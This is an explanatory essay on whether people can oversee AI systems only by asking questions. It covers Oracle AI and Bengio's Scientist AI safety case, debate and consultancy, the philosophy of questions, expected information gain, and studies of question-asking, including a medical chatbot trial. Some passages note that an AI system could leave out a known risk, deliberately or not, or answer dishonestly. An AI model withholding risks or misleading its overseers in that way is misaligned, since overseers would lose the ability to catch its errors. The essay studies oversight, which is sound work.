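# Can people oversee AI by asking questions alone?

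## The proposal and the argument against it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces, judge whether it is wrong or harmful, and step in when it is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says the purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk and describes two kinds of people who do it. Domain experts have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts are trained to detect AI failures. Domain knowledge is knowledge and practised skill in the field a question is about, such as pharmacology for a drug dose or database engineering for a change to a database.

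As AI systems answer more of the questions that people used to work out for themselves, people might stay in charge by continuing to ask the questions. Under this arrangement, called question-only oversight, people pose questions to an AI system and judge its replies, but no longer work out answers themselves. The main objection is that asking good questions requires knowledge of the field, which fades when people stop working out answers.

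The proposal has three versions that are easily confused: a forecast about work, a design for safe AI systems, and a way of supervising AI answers. Only the last two are claims about control.

### The forecast about work

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast hosted by the organisational psychologist Adam Grant that people would still value ability, though less of the "raw, intellectual horsepower" kind. He then gave the forecast in what he called "the kind of dumb version of this": figuring out what to ask will matter more than figuring out the answer. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) quotes that sentence in full, while a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego left out the "dumb version" preface. The CNBC report noted that the remark could mean asking other people good questions or writing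 good prompts for chatbots, and that OpenAI did not immediately clarify. Neither reading concerns whether people can catch a machine's mistakes.

In *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future*, Kelly (2017) had already expected the human role to be asking questions "at least for a while". People apply the same idea to mathematics, with mathematicians posing problems for machines to solve. Fortune (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling his questions more valuable intellectual property than his answers. But Huang also told companies to build some of their own computing infrastructure so that they understand the components, so his advice was not limited to asking questions.

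Choudary and Van Alstyne (2025) make a longer, economic argument for the forecast in *As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer*. They argue that when something scarce becomes abundant, value moves to whatever is still scarce, and that language models make plausible answers abundant. The paper cites a 14% productivity gain for call-centre workers, whose questions tend to have clear answers, and a possible 10% loss of profit for inexperienced entrepreneurs who take a model's advice on questions without clear answers.

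The essay is about where value lies, but two of its points bear on control. First, a client who buys guidance and cannot assess the questions behind it has no reliable way to tell what the guidance is worth. Second, curiosity alone does not produce good questions, because the asker also needs a theory of what ought to happen in order to notice when a plausible answer does not fit. Their example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in the 1840s asked doctors to wash their hands between autopsies and deliveries because he had a theory of "cadaverous particles", decades before Pasteur's evidence about germs. So even these advocates of asking think it depends on knowing something, though they value theory more than a stock of correct answers.

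### The safety design

The safety design limits what the AI system does, while the forecast concerns what people do. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The design responds to the worry that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future. A system that can only answer questions has fewer means of doing so. The paper warns that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. One is clear from the definition, since an answer affects the world as soon as somebody follows it.

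Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has adapted the idea. He wants to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. He calls his system the Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. His launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, describes a system without agency or memory that assigns probabilities to statements, given other statements. In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) presented the formal safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

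In the proposed system, software would first relabel the training text, so that "the Earth is flat" on a web page becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat". It reserves the plain factual form for measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to explain these records. To query it, a user supplies a statement y and a context x. The Predictor returns a number, Q(y | x), which is its estimate of the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner with the same assumptions and data would give to y in that context. Before the system releases the answer, a guardrail checks how much releasing it would raise the predicted odds of specified harms, compared with staying silent. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

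The safety claim rests on something that LawZero leaves out of training. Nothing in the process rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training therefore has no direct reason to favour answers that steer people. From this and other assumptions they derive a bound:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

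A Predictor is dangerous if its probability of causing a given harm, even behind the guardrail, is above a set level. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they fall short of the training objective. C_bad is the factor by which training might raise that share. As an invented example, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers. But this is a premise they argue for but do not prove, and they give only requirements for relabelling the data, not a finished algorithm.

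If the case holds, it removes one fear, that the system slants its answers to pursue its own goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger systems that developers build on top of the Predictor. The case also does not settle whether the training data contain enough for even an ideal reasoner to recognise a given hazard.

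It also matters who asks the question. In ordinary use, someone must choose y and fill in x, and an honest probability can still mislead if the statement is irrelevant or the context lacks a crucial fact. With the guardrail, code submits the question about harm for every proposed action, so no user has to think of it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could go further and turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. Whether such a system only answers questions or also acts depends on what people connect to it.

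### Supervision by questioning

In the supervision version, a person already has an answer, usually from an ordinary AI system, and questions it before accepting it. Many software engineers work this way, although most can still write code themselves. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily check. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would recognise.

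These are self-reports from one company about models from 2025, so the delegation figures have probably changed since. The security engineer's difficulty does not depend on those figures. Researchers also study supervision by questioning under controlled conditions, and two examples are consultancy and debate. In consultancy, a less informed judge questions one AI that argues for an answer. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before such a judge.

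### The jobs of a question

A task question tells the AI what to work on. A question can also supply facts that the system lacks. One Anthropic employee described a "cold start problem", meaning that the employee had context about the team's code that Claude lacked. A probing question is meant to reveal whether an earlier answer is wrong. In each case, somebody then has to judge the reply, which is separate work from asking the question.

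Suppose a company wants to move its customers' orders from an old database to a new one, which engineers call a migration. An AI system has written a script that copies every record across and then points the website at the new database. Someone who knows nothing about databases asks the AI, "Is this migration safe?" The AI may say yes and truthfully explain that the script makes a backup first and ran without errors on a test copy.

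An engineer asks what happens to records written during the switch. If copying takes forty minutes and customers keep ordering, an order that arrives after the script has read that part of the old database never reaches the new one. The trial run could not show this, because nobody was placing orders in the test copy. Unlike "Is this safe?", which leaves open what safety includes, the engineer's question is about a specific moment when plans of this kind fail. A truthful answer must either explain how the plan handles late orders or admit that it doesn't.

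If the novice were given the engineer's question to ask, the reply would be that the website will write each new order to both databases during the switch. An engineer would then ask what happens if one of the two writes fails, or if a customer cancels an order that the script has already copied. The novice doesn't know enough to judge the reply or to ask these follow-up questions, however fluent the reply sounds.

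People in that position fall back on cues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automated checks of its parts.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a finding that resembles the migration case. The flaw there was data leakage, in which a predictive model is trained on information that should have been withheld and so appears more accurate than it is. Only two participants noticed or explicitly avoided it, and both were data scientists with expertise in the domain. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper also found that experts can miss subtle errors that need careful checking, so domain knowledge may be necessary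 for catching such flaws, but it is not sufficient.

### The argument

The argument against question-only oversight adds a claim about how people keep their knowledge:

1. People who only ask keep control only if their questions expose wrong or harmful answers.
2. Framing such questions, and judging the replies, takes domain knowledge.
3. Keeping that knowledge takes practice at answering.
4. When AI answers, people lose that practice.
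5. So question-only oversight wears away what it depends on.

The argument applies directly to supervision, and to the safety design wherever a person has to choose the query or judge the answer. It doesn't affect the forecast about work, because asking could become the most valuable human skill in the economy even while people were getting worse at it.

Some of Anthropic's staff worried that most of this argument applied to them. They feared that the skills they needed to write and critique code would atrophy, and some thought they might become less able to supervise Claude. Their worry shows that people close to the technology find the argument plausible, but it does not measure any loss of skill.

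Premise 4 is only partly an empirical claim. Under pure question-only oversight, people by definition stop working out answers, so they lose that practice immediately. How much practice they lose is an open question only in mixed arrangements, where they still work out some answers themselves.

A defender of the proposal can dispute any step of the argument. Control may not require people to ask questions, in which case premise 1 is false. Automated tests or a second AI system might catch errors that nobody thought to ask about, and a predictor that is honest by design might leave fewer errors to catch.

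One objection to premise 2 is that the necessary knowledge may be general rather than specific to the field. Oversight experts study how AI systems fail and may know little about the field. Choudary and Van Alstyne recall that the management scholar Clayton Christensen could help clients think without knowing more about microchips than they did. A more radical possibility comes from theoretical computer science. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful, untrusted prover and rarely accepts a false claim. An AI system might also suggest the probing questions.

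Answering questions may be less important for keeping knowledge than premise 3 implies. People might keep enough knowledge by studying, reviewing finished work, or questioning AI systems, if questioning turns out to be useful practice. One objection to premise 4 is that people could set aside some problems to solve on their own, though this would mean giving up the pure arrangement. AI may also widen the range of work people practise. Some of Anthropic's engineers reported doing capable work in areas of software they would once have been scared to touch.

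The step to the conclusion can also be challenged. It assumes that "domain knowledge" means the same thing throughout, but the skill that fades may not be the one people need to ask good probing questions. An engineer might forget the commands for copying a database and still remember to ask about late orders. The conclusion also doesn't specify how quickly oversight would weaken. If AI errors become rarer faster than people lose the ability to find them, the harm that oversight misses could shrink even as oversight weakens.

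## What a question requires the asker to know already

Premise 2 of the argument, that framing good questions takes domain knowledge, relates to an old problem in philosophy. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates refutes one definition of virtue after another, until Meno asks how you can look for a thing "when you are wholly ignorant of what it is". Fordham University's *Meno's Paradox* presents this as a dilemma: if you already know the answer to your question, asking is pointless, and if you don't, you could not recognise the right answer even if you stumbled on it. For example, someone who doesn't know what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether it has a thousand angles or a thousand and one.

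The standard reply to Meno's paradox is that people are rarely wholly ignorant of what they are looking for. They have some true beliefs about it, and those are enough to start with. Haas and Vogt, in *Incomplete Ignorance*, say that an inquirer does not know the answer to her question but must know something, or she could not ask it. Scholars disagree about how broadly Plato meant the paradox to apply. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that it targets the kind of knowledge Socrates had been demanding, which is grounded in explanatory definitions.

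Socrates answers Meno with a demonstration. He asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first suggests doubling the side, which makes the area four times as large. After more questions he sees his mistake and eventually agrees that the new square's side should be the diagonal of the old one. According to a reconstruction from MIT OpenCourseWare, the boy answers from his own opinions and nobody tells him what to say.

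So a beginner can make a lot of progress from partial beliefs. But Socrates, who knew the geometry, chose the questions. In question-only oversight, the person who knows less has to ask the questions.

### What a question takes for granted

Some of what an asker needs to know is in the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* reports that, as the logicians Belnap and Steel define it, a question presupposes a statement when it can have a true answer only if that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting happened. If it didn't, the best reply is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition, such as "The meeting did not take place."

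An asker with false beliefs about a field tends to ask questions with false presuppositions. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, gives an example from old medicine, the question of why yellow bile causes warm diseases while phlegm causes cold ones. The question is intelligible but has no correct answer. A helpful expert would correct the asker, who would then learn something, but an answerer that went along with the question would leave the mistake in place.

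Linguists and logicians have also tried to say what a question means. Hamblin proposed in 1973 that questions set up a "choice-situation" between the propositions that count as answers. In a stricter account, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) held that a question partitions the possibilities, dividing them into cells that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. If only Paul and Nina might come to dinner, "Who is coming?" divides the possibilities into four cells: both, only Paul, only Nina, and neither. A complete answer picks out one cell.

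The partition view has trouble with some questions. If someone asks, "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", the reply that Ann isn't coming makes the question moot without answering it in the way the asker intended, and a simple partition cannot distinguish that reply from an intended answer. More importantly for the argument about oversight, the partition view is a theory of meaning and does not show that the asker could list the cells. You can ask who is coming to dinner without knowing any guest's name. The semantics of questions therefore gives premise 2 less support than it might seem to.

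### Questions that people cannot form

In *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992), the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger studied the limits on people's ability to conceive and formulate questions. Wilholt builds on his work and says that to be aware of a particular piece of your own ignorance, you have to understand the question, believe that it has a correct answer, and believe that you don't know that answer. Columbus didn't meet the last condition. He asked how far it was from the Canary Islands to Japan, but he thought he roughly knew, so he had no reason to keep asking. The real distance was almost five times his figure.

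Bromberger also described what he called a p-predicament, in which a person believes that a question has a right answer but can think of no answer that survives obvious objections. One of his examples is a prison guard who finds an escape tunnel and cannot imagine where the prisoner put the dirt. The guard can still ask where it went, so a person does not need to know the possible answers to ask a question.

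A person in a b-predicament cannot conceive of the correct answer to their question. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier wanted to know why Mercury's orbit slowly shifts, and he thought an undiscovered planet was pulling on it. The correct explanation needed general relativity, which nobody had yet formulated, so he could not have found it by testing every cause he could think of.

Sometimes people lack the concepts they need to ask a question. Wilholt imagines an Aristotelian physicist who believes that heavenly bodies move in circles by nature. The question "What force keeps the planets on their paths?" would make no sense to him. He might also wrongly believe that mayflies have four legs, but he could correct that mistake by looking. Much of what a novice misses in a database migration is probably closer to the mistake about mayflies. Anyone can understand the problem of late orders, but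 somebody has to mention it first.

Before people can ask anything, they also have to put a need into words. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes how library users do this, drawing on taped interviews with librarians and information specialists. He distinguishes four levels:

- The visceral need is unexpressed, and may be only a vague dissatisfaction.
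- The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's own mind.
- The formalized need is a clear statement of the question.
- The compromised need is the question as the person recasts it to suit what the library's files seem able to deliver.

Users tended to arrive with the compromised version of their question. One asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to be working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Taylor found that people often could not define what they wanted but could discuss why they needed it. This is encouraging for overseeing AI by questions alone, because people may still know clearly what their purposes are even after they have stopped keeping up with the field.

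In Taylor's account, however, a knowledgeable helper turned the asker's purpose into a usable question. When someone asked about "contact terminals", the librarian went through several kinds of electrical terminal before finding the right one, and credited this to practical experience in radio engineering. Taylor relied on professionals' descriptions of their own work and noted that no quantitative data on such conversations existed.

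### Expected information gain

Cognitive scientists can put a number on how good a question is. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, use expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer to a question will reduce the asker's uncertainty. In simplified notation:

EIG(x) = Σ p(d | x) × [H(before) − H(after d)]

Here x is the question, d is a possible answer, and p(d | x) is the probability the asker assigns to that answer. The sum runs over all possible answers. H is the asker's uncertainty in bits. When n possibilities are equally likely, H is log₂ n, so two possibilities give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3 bits.

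Suppose a database migration has gone wrong, and some customers' order histories no longer match between the old database and the new one. An engineer knows of eight faults that could cause this and thinks them equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. Four would occur during copying, and the other four only after the website had switched to the new database. The engineer asks, "Did the histories match just before the switch?" Either answer leaves four faults, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit.

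Now suppose that the engineer asks about a single fault instead: "Is the time zone set wrongly?" There is one chance in eight of a "yes", which removes all the uncertainty. Otherwise seven faults remain, and log₂ 7 is about 2.81 bits:

1/8 × (3 − 0) + 7/8 × (3 − 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

A lucky guess reveals a lot, but it is too rare to make up for how little the asker learns in the other seven cases. A question that splits the faults evenly gives nearly twice as much information on average.

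There is also a ninth possible fault, which the engineer has never heard of. The new database ignores capital letters, so it has merged the accounts of customers whose login names differ only in their capitals. A colleague who knew of all nine faults and thought them equally likely could ask whether the database ignores capitals. If a "yes" would identify this fault and a "no" would rule it out, the question would give the colleague about 0.50 bits of information on average. The answer has no bearing on the eight faults on the engineer's list, so the engineer's uncertainty stays at 3 bits and the question scores zero.

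Careful questioning does not make up for a list of possible faults that omits the real one. If an engineer lists eight faults, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will identify any one of them, because three answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, one for each fault. If the real fault is a ninth, truthful answers will still produce one of those eight patterns. The engineer will then be certain of the wrong fault, and may find out only when the repair fails.

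A sensible engineer might add an entry called "something else" and give it a ninth of the probability. Asking "Is it something that isn't on my list?" would then be worth the same 0.50 bits. The entry would give the engineer a reason to keep looking, but the formula still could not direct the engineer to capital letters. Using the formula requires knowing how likely each answer is under each possibility, and an unspecified fault implies nothing about capital letters.

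### Composing questions and recognising good ones

Finding the best question is hard even with a complete list of possibilities. Rothe and colleagues tested this with a version of Battleship in which three ships, each two to four tiles long, lie hidden on a six-by-six grid. About 1.6 million arrangements are possible. Participants read detailed instructions, took quizzes on the rules and played practice rounds, so they all knew what kinds of arrangement were possible.

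In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. The answer had to be a single piece of information, such as a number or one coordinate. The researchers analysed 605 of the 720 questions, after removing those that broke the rules, were ambiguous or were too hard to model.

People asked inventive questions, but rarely the best ones. Only 13% of the questions simply asked about one tile, and the richer ones had a higher average information gain, 1.26 bits against 0.75. Four people asked for the location of the top left part of the purple ship, a clever question that the researchers had not thought of. But on every board, most questions were much less informative than the best one anybody asked. The correlation between how often people asked a question and its information gain averaged only 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a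 perfect match.

In the second experiment, 45 people ranked six questions from the first experiment for each board instead of composing their own. Their average rankings correlated with information gain at 0.89, while how often people had come up with those same questions correlated with it at −0.04. In the third experiment, 41 people also received the answer to their top-ranked question and could earn money by using it to fill in the board. The correlation between rankings and information gain was 0.87.

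The design probably sharpened this contrast. The researchers picked each set of six questions to differ widely in quality and popularity, which would make the good ones easier to spot. On one board where the six were more alike in quality, the correlation in the second experiment nearly disappeared.

In this study, people who knew the possibilities still had difficulty composing a good question, but they could often recognise one that someone else had written, so an overseer might not have to invent every question. However, the people ranking the questions knew the possibilities, and a novice looking at six questions about a database would not. Other experiments have compared novices with trained people, but this study did not.

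### Open questions

An overseer could ask "What could go wrong?" without having a list of possible faults or knowing anything about databases. The Battleship results do not count against this question, because the rule about single pieces of information excluded fully open questions. Open questions can even have higher expected information gain. If the engineer asks "Which fault is it?" and gets a true answer from the list of eight, the gain is the full 3 bits, while a yes-or-no question can average at most 1. An answerer might also name the fault involving capital letters, which no calculation over the engineer's list could have found. So if premise 2 means that people without domain knowledge can't ask anything useful, it is false.

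But an open question lets the answerer choose which possibilities to mention. Rothe and colleagues give the example of asking a friend, "Where are my car keys?" The friend could reply "Somewhere in your apartment" or "On your desk, to the left of your laptop", and both could be true. Similarly, an AI system could answer "What could go wrong?" with five real risks and leave out the late orders, deliberately or not. The novice could look up all five and find them accurate, but nothing in the reply would show that a sixth was missing.

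An open question may also need work before its answer is useful. In *Ignorance and Investigation*, Vogt and Haas consider someone who asks what a good way to live is, and who may have to refine her terms and acquire new concepts as she goes. In a migration, "wrong" is similarly unsettled, since it could mean a lost order, a slow website or a leaked address. Like Taylor's library users, the novice can say what matters: "We can put up with an hour offline, but we can't lose a single order. What could make us lose one?" This is a much better question, and asking it takes knowledge of the business rather than of databases. But the novice still can't tell whether the list of dangers in the reply is complete. Open questions do little to solve this second half of Meno's problem, recognising the right answer.

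### The assumption of honest answers

All of these calculations assume honest answers. In the Battleship experiments, participants were asked to imagine an answerer who knew the hidden board and "would always answer honestly". If the AI system that wrote the migration script would say the histories matched before the switch whatever the fault, its answer carries no information and the real gain is zero. An engineer who trusts the answer will still count it as 1 bit and rule out the four copying faults, perhaps including the real one.

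The formula can allow for errors if the engineer knows how common they are. If the system answers correctly nine times in ten and its mistakes are random, the value of that question falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. The engineer can't make this correction without knowing how often the system answers falsely, or about which faults. Interactive proofs are meant for answerers whose errors are unknown in this way.

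## Experiments on knowledge and the quality of questions

If premise 2 is right, people who know more about a subject should ask better questions about it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, at first with people learning from a text and more recently with people consulting AI systems. Most of their results support the premise, though this depends a lot on what counts as a better question.

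### Counting questions

A research seminar on computer techniques was meant for beginners, but they asked few questions, and experienced programmers came to dominate the discussion. To explain this, Miyake and Norman (1978) proposed in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* that people ask the most questions when the material is somewhat beyond what they know. They suggested that people lack a framework for forming questions when the material is far too hard, and have no gaps in their knowledge to ask about once they have mastered it.

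To test this, they recruited 60 psychology undergraduates who knew nothing about computers. Half spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a text editor called ED. Everyone then studied a different editor, NED, from one of two manuals, which made four groups of 15. The easy manual used everyday language and began with concrete examples, while the hard one used technical language and began with abstract explanations. Students read a sentence or two at a time from index cards and said all their thoughts and questions aloud, but the experimenter never answered.

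Because some people talk more than others, Miyake and Norman first had each student read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game, and ask questions about it. They used the number of questions each student asked to adjust the later scores. Their strictest measure was the number of concepts a student asked about, leaving out repeats, paraphrases and empty questions.

| Average per student | Novices, easy manual | Trained, easy manual | Novices, hard manual | Trained, hard manual |
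|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, adjusted score | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Concepts, raw count | 15.1 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Hypotheses, raw count | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Questions about the board game | 4.7 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

As predicted, the adjusted scores show that novices asked about more concepts than trained students when the manual was easy and about fewer when it was hard. The novices with the hard manual often turned back to earlier cards, so they were probably trying to understand it. Miyake and Norman concluded that these novices could not tell what they had to learn first to make progress.

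The raw counts give this conclusion much less support. On the hard manual, trained students asked about an average of 15.3 concepts and novices asked about 12.5. The standard deviation in both groups was 7.6, and with 15 students in each, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Much of the adjusted gap comes from the board game, Owari. The novices who later got the hard manual had asked the most questions about the game, and the adjustment divides by the number of those questions. The adjustment is fair if these novices were more talkative in general, but it exaggerates the effect of training if they only found the game more confusing.

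The crossover is statistically significant even without the adjustment, as Miyake and Norman point out, but in the raw figures it comes mainly from the trained students with the easy manual, who asked about only 5.9 concepts. The experiment therefore shows most clearly that people ask less about material they already understand. This gives little support to premise 2, because having few questions about a simple plan doesn't make an engineer a worse overseer.

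A count of questions also doesn't measure how good they were. Novices and trained students offered almost the same number of hypotheses about the hard manual. A hypothesis here is a question that contains a guess at the answer, and one of the paper's examples is "Is NED a person?"

### Specific questions and plausible faults

Later researchers looked at what people asked as well as how much. *Question asking* (van der Meij, 1990) reports experiments in which fifth-graders had to give the meanings of words and could ask a specific question, a global question or none. In the database migration, "Is this safe?" would be a global question, and "What happens to orders that arrive during the switch?" would be a specific one.

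In van der Meij's study, pupils with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones when they had to produce their own questions instead of selecting them. Even knowledgeable pupils asked less useful questions when they had to produce their own. People in the Battleship experiments also found composing questions harder than choosing them, but they all knew the possibilities, whereas van der Meij compared children with different levels of prior knowledge.

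Another of his results bears on premise 3, that people keep their knowledge by practising answering. Pupils asked many more questions if they first had to give a provisional answer. He suggests that committing to an answer makes people monitor their understanding and feel less awkward about asking. Overseers who only ask questions skip this step. An organisation could require them to write down a guess before reading the AI's reply, but they would then be working out answers again, at least a little.

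According to Otero and Graesser's PREG model, people ask genuine questions when they encounter a contradiction, an obstacle, an odd result or something else that clashes with what they expect. Someone who knows little about a subject has few expectations about it, and so will notice few clashes.

In experiments on the model, college students read illustrated texts about everyday devices and then had three minutes to ask questions about a breakdown. In one breakdown, the key turns in a cylinder lock but the bolt doesn't move. A good question would be about the cam, a part inside the lock that should turn and draw back the bolt. Asking whether this is the right key would be a poor question, because the wrong key wouldn't have turned. Students who understood the devices better asked a higher proportion of questions about plausible faults, but they didn't ask more questions overall.

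This is better evidence for premise 2 than a count of questions, because the purpose of a probing question is to find plausible faults. It may also understate the novice's difficulty. The students were told at the start of the task that the lock had broken, but someone reading an AI system's migration plan gets no such warning.

In *Question Asking During Tutoring*, Graesser and Person (1994) analysed real tutoring sessions in which college students learned research methods and seventh-graders learned algebra. Among the college students, achievement was correlated with the quality of their questions once they had some experience of tutoring, but not with the number they asked. The correlation does not show whether better questions led to higher achievement or the reverse.

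Students asked questions roughly 240 times as often in tutoring as in classrooms. This may be partly because students are less afraid of looking ignorant when they are alone with a tutor. Graesser and Person list that fear among the barriers to asking questions, and a private conversation with an AI system probably reduces it too. But they also list difficulty in noticing what one doesn't know, which privacy doesn't reduce.

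### Training people to ask

If asking good questions is partly a skill of its own, people might learn it without learning the field. Sullins, Acuff and colleagues (2018), in *When Knowledge Isn't Power*, tried to teach it to college students in about 25 minutes. The trained group watched an animated teacher coach two animated students, then practised writing questions and received feedback. A comparison group spent the time labelling pictures. Fewer than 50 people took part.

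The training was about "deep" questions, which call for an explanation and often start with "why", "how" or "what if". For example, asking how a computer's processor uses its memory is deep, while asking whether it uses memory is shallow. Afterwards, the trained group asked more deep questions than the comparison group by 2.56 standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

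The training also seemed to help the least knowledgeable students most. Trained students with low scores on a test of general knowledge improved by almost two letter grades on a reading test, while those with high scores improved by 1%. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The knowledge test covered science, history and literature in general, rather than what students knew about earthquakes and heart disease, the topics of the reading test.

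Novices can evidently learn the form of a good question quickly, but the form is a poor guide to whether a question will expose an error. "Do orders placed during the copying reach the new database?" is shallow by this classification because it can be answered "yes" or "no", yet it is directly about the fault. "How does the migration work?" is deep but, like other open questions, can be answered without mentioning those orders.

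Practice in asking questions had smaller effects on young children. Park, Colantonio and colleagues, in *Question asking practice fosters aspects of curiosity in science content*, found that it improved some aspects of curiosity. But the children who practised came up with about as many new questions as those who had only listened, an average of 3.21 compared with 3.18.

Example questions may help a novice more than general advice. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* reports that children and adults reuse and recombine concepts from questions they have already encountered. A novice with a list of questions that engineers asked about earlier migrations could therefore do better than one who knows only to ask "how" and "why". The list would help least with a fault that no engineer had thought to ask about.

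### Learning a subject over a semester

A recent study in *npj Science of Learning* followed 68 undergraduates as their knowledge grew. Tuval Raz and Yoed Kenett, of the Technion in Israel, tested them in the first and last weeks of an introductory psychology course. *Asking complex questions improves creative project scores but hurts multiple-choice exam grades* (Dolan, 2026) describes the tasks. The researchers measured general question-asking by having students write unusual questions about everyday objects, such as a sock or a clock, and subject-specific question-asking by having them write questions about psychology and scientific experiments. They then counted the questions and scored them for originality and complexity.

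Over the semester, the students' questions about psychology improved, while their questions on a general task stayed the same or even got worse. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from doing the same task twice. But the students also did the general task twice without improving, so learning psychology is the likelier explanation. This is evidence against the objection that general questioning skill can replace knowledge of the field.

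*The Role of Knowledge in Inquiry*, the preprint of the study, reports that both kinds of asking were negatively correlated with scores on the course's multiple-choice exam. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge improves questions, because that finding compares students with themselves at an earlier date, while the exam correlation compares them with one another. Everybody's questions can improve with learning even if the best exam-takers ask plainer questions than their classmates.

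Raz and Kenett suggest that an exploratory frame of mind suits complex questions but not exams that reward quick recall. The scoring may also explain part of the result, because originality and complexity are not the same as usefulness. The engineer's question about late orders, for example, is useful but neither original nor complex. Dolan reports that students who asked complex questions in the first week tended to get lower grades on a later research project. Raz interprets this as a sign that students who did not yet know the material were overcomplicating things.

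The preprint's abstract links good project grades to a general ability to ask questions, but Dolan's account links them to original and complex questions about psychology at the end of the course. Students did the project in groups and shared a grade, so neither link is strong evidence about individual students.

This study is consistent with a narrower form of Premise 2. Learning a field seems to improve people's questions about it, but not simply through the knowledge that a multiple-choice exam measures. This gives some support to the objection that the skill that fades may not be the one people need to ask questions. However, Raz and Kenett studied students who were gaining knowledge, and experts who are losing it may be different.

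### Lay people and medical chatbots

Unlike these experiments, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), involved an AI system that already had the answers. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Each of the 1,298 participants, all British adults, played the patient, listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

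The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions used to score the answers.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants talked with the models, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but these participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action, and only 43% of those answers were correct.

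The fall from about 95% to around 69% happened before the model had told the user about any relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. All the participants had the complete scenario but did not know which facts mattered.

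Two participants described the same dangerous headache, a symptom of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. A model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, points out that the first had emphasised how suddenly the headache came on, and the second had not mentioned it. You would need some medical knowledge to realise that this detail was worth mentioning.

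The models also caused some of the loss. In two of the sampled conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

Beginners who use AI to write computer programs also leave important information out of their prompts. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students' prompts failed because they lacked technical vocabulary or included too little information. The information in a prompt predicted success, while poor vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students also got stuck making trivial edits. A glossary would probably not have helped them much, because their main difficulty was knowing what to tell the model.

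### Judging the reply

In the medical experiment, a relevant condition appeared on the screen in around 69% of conversations but in under 34.5% of users' final answers. This drop of at least 34 percentage points was larger than the earlier loss of 26 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

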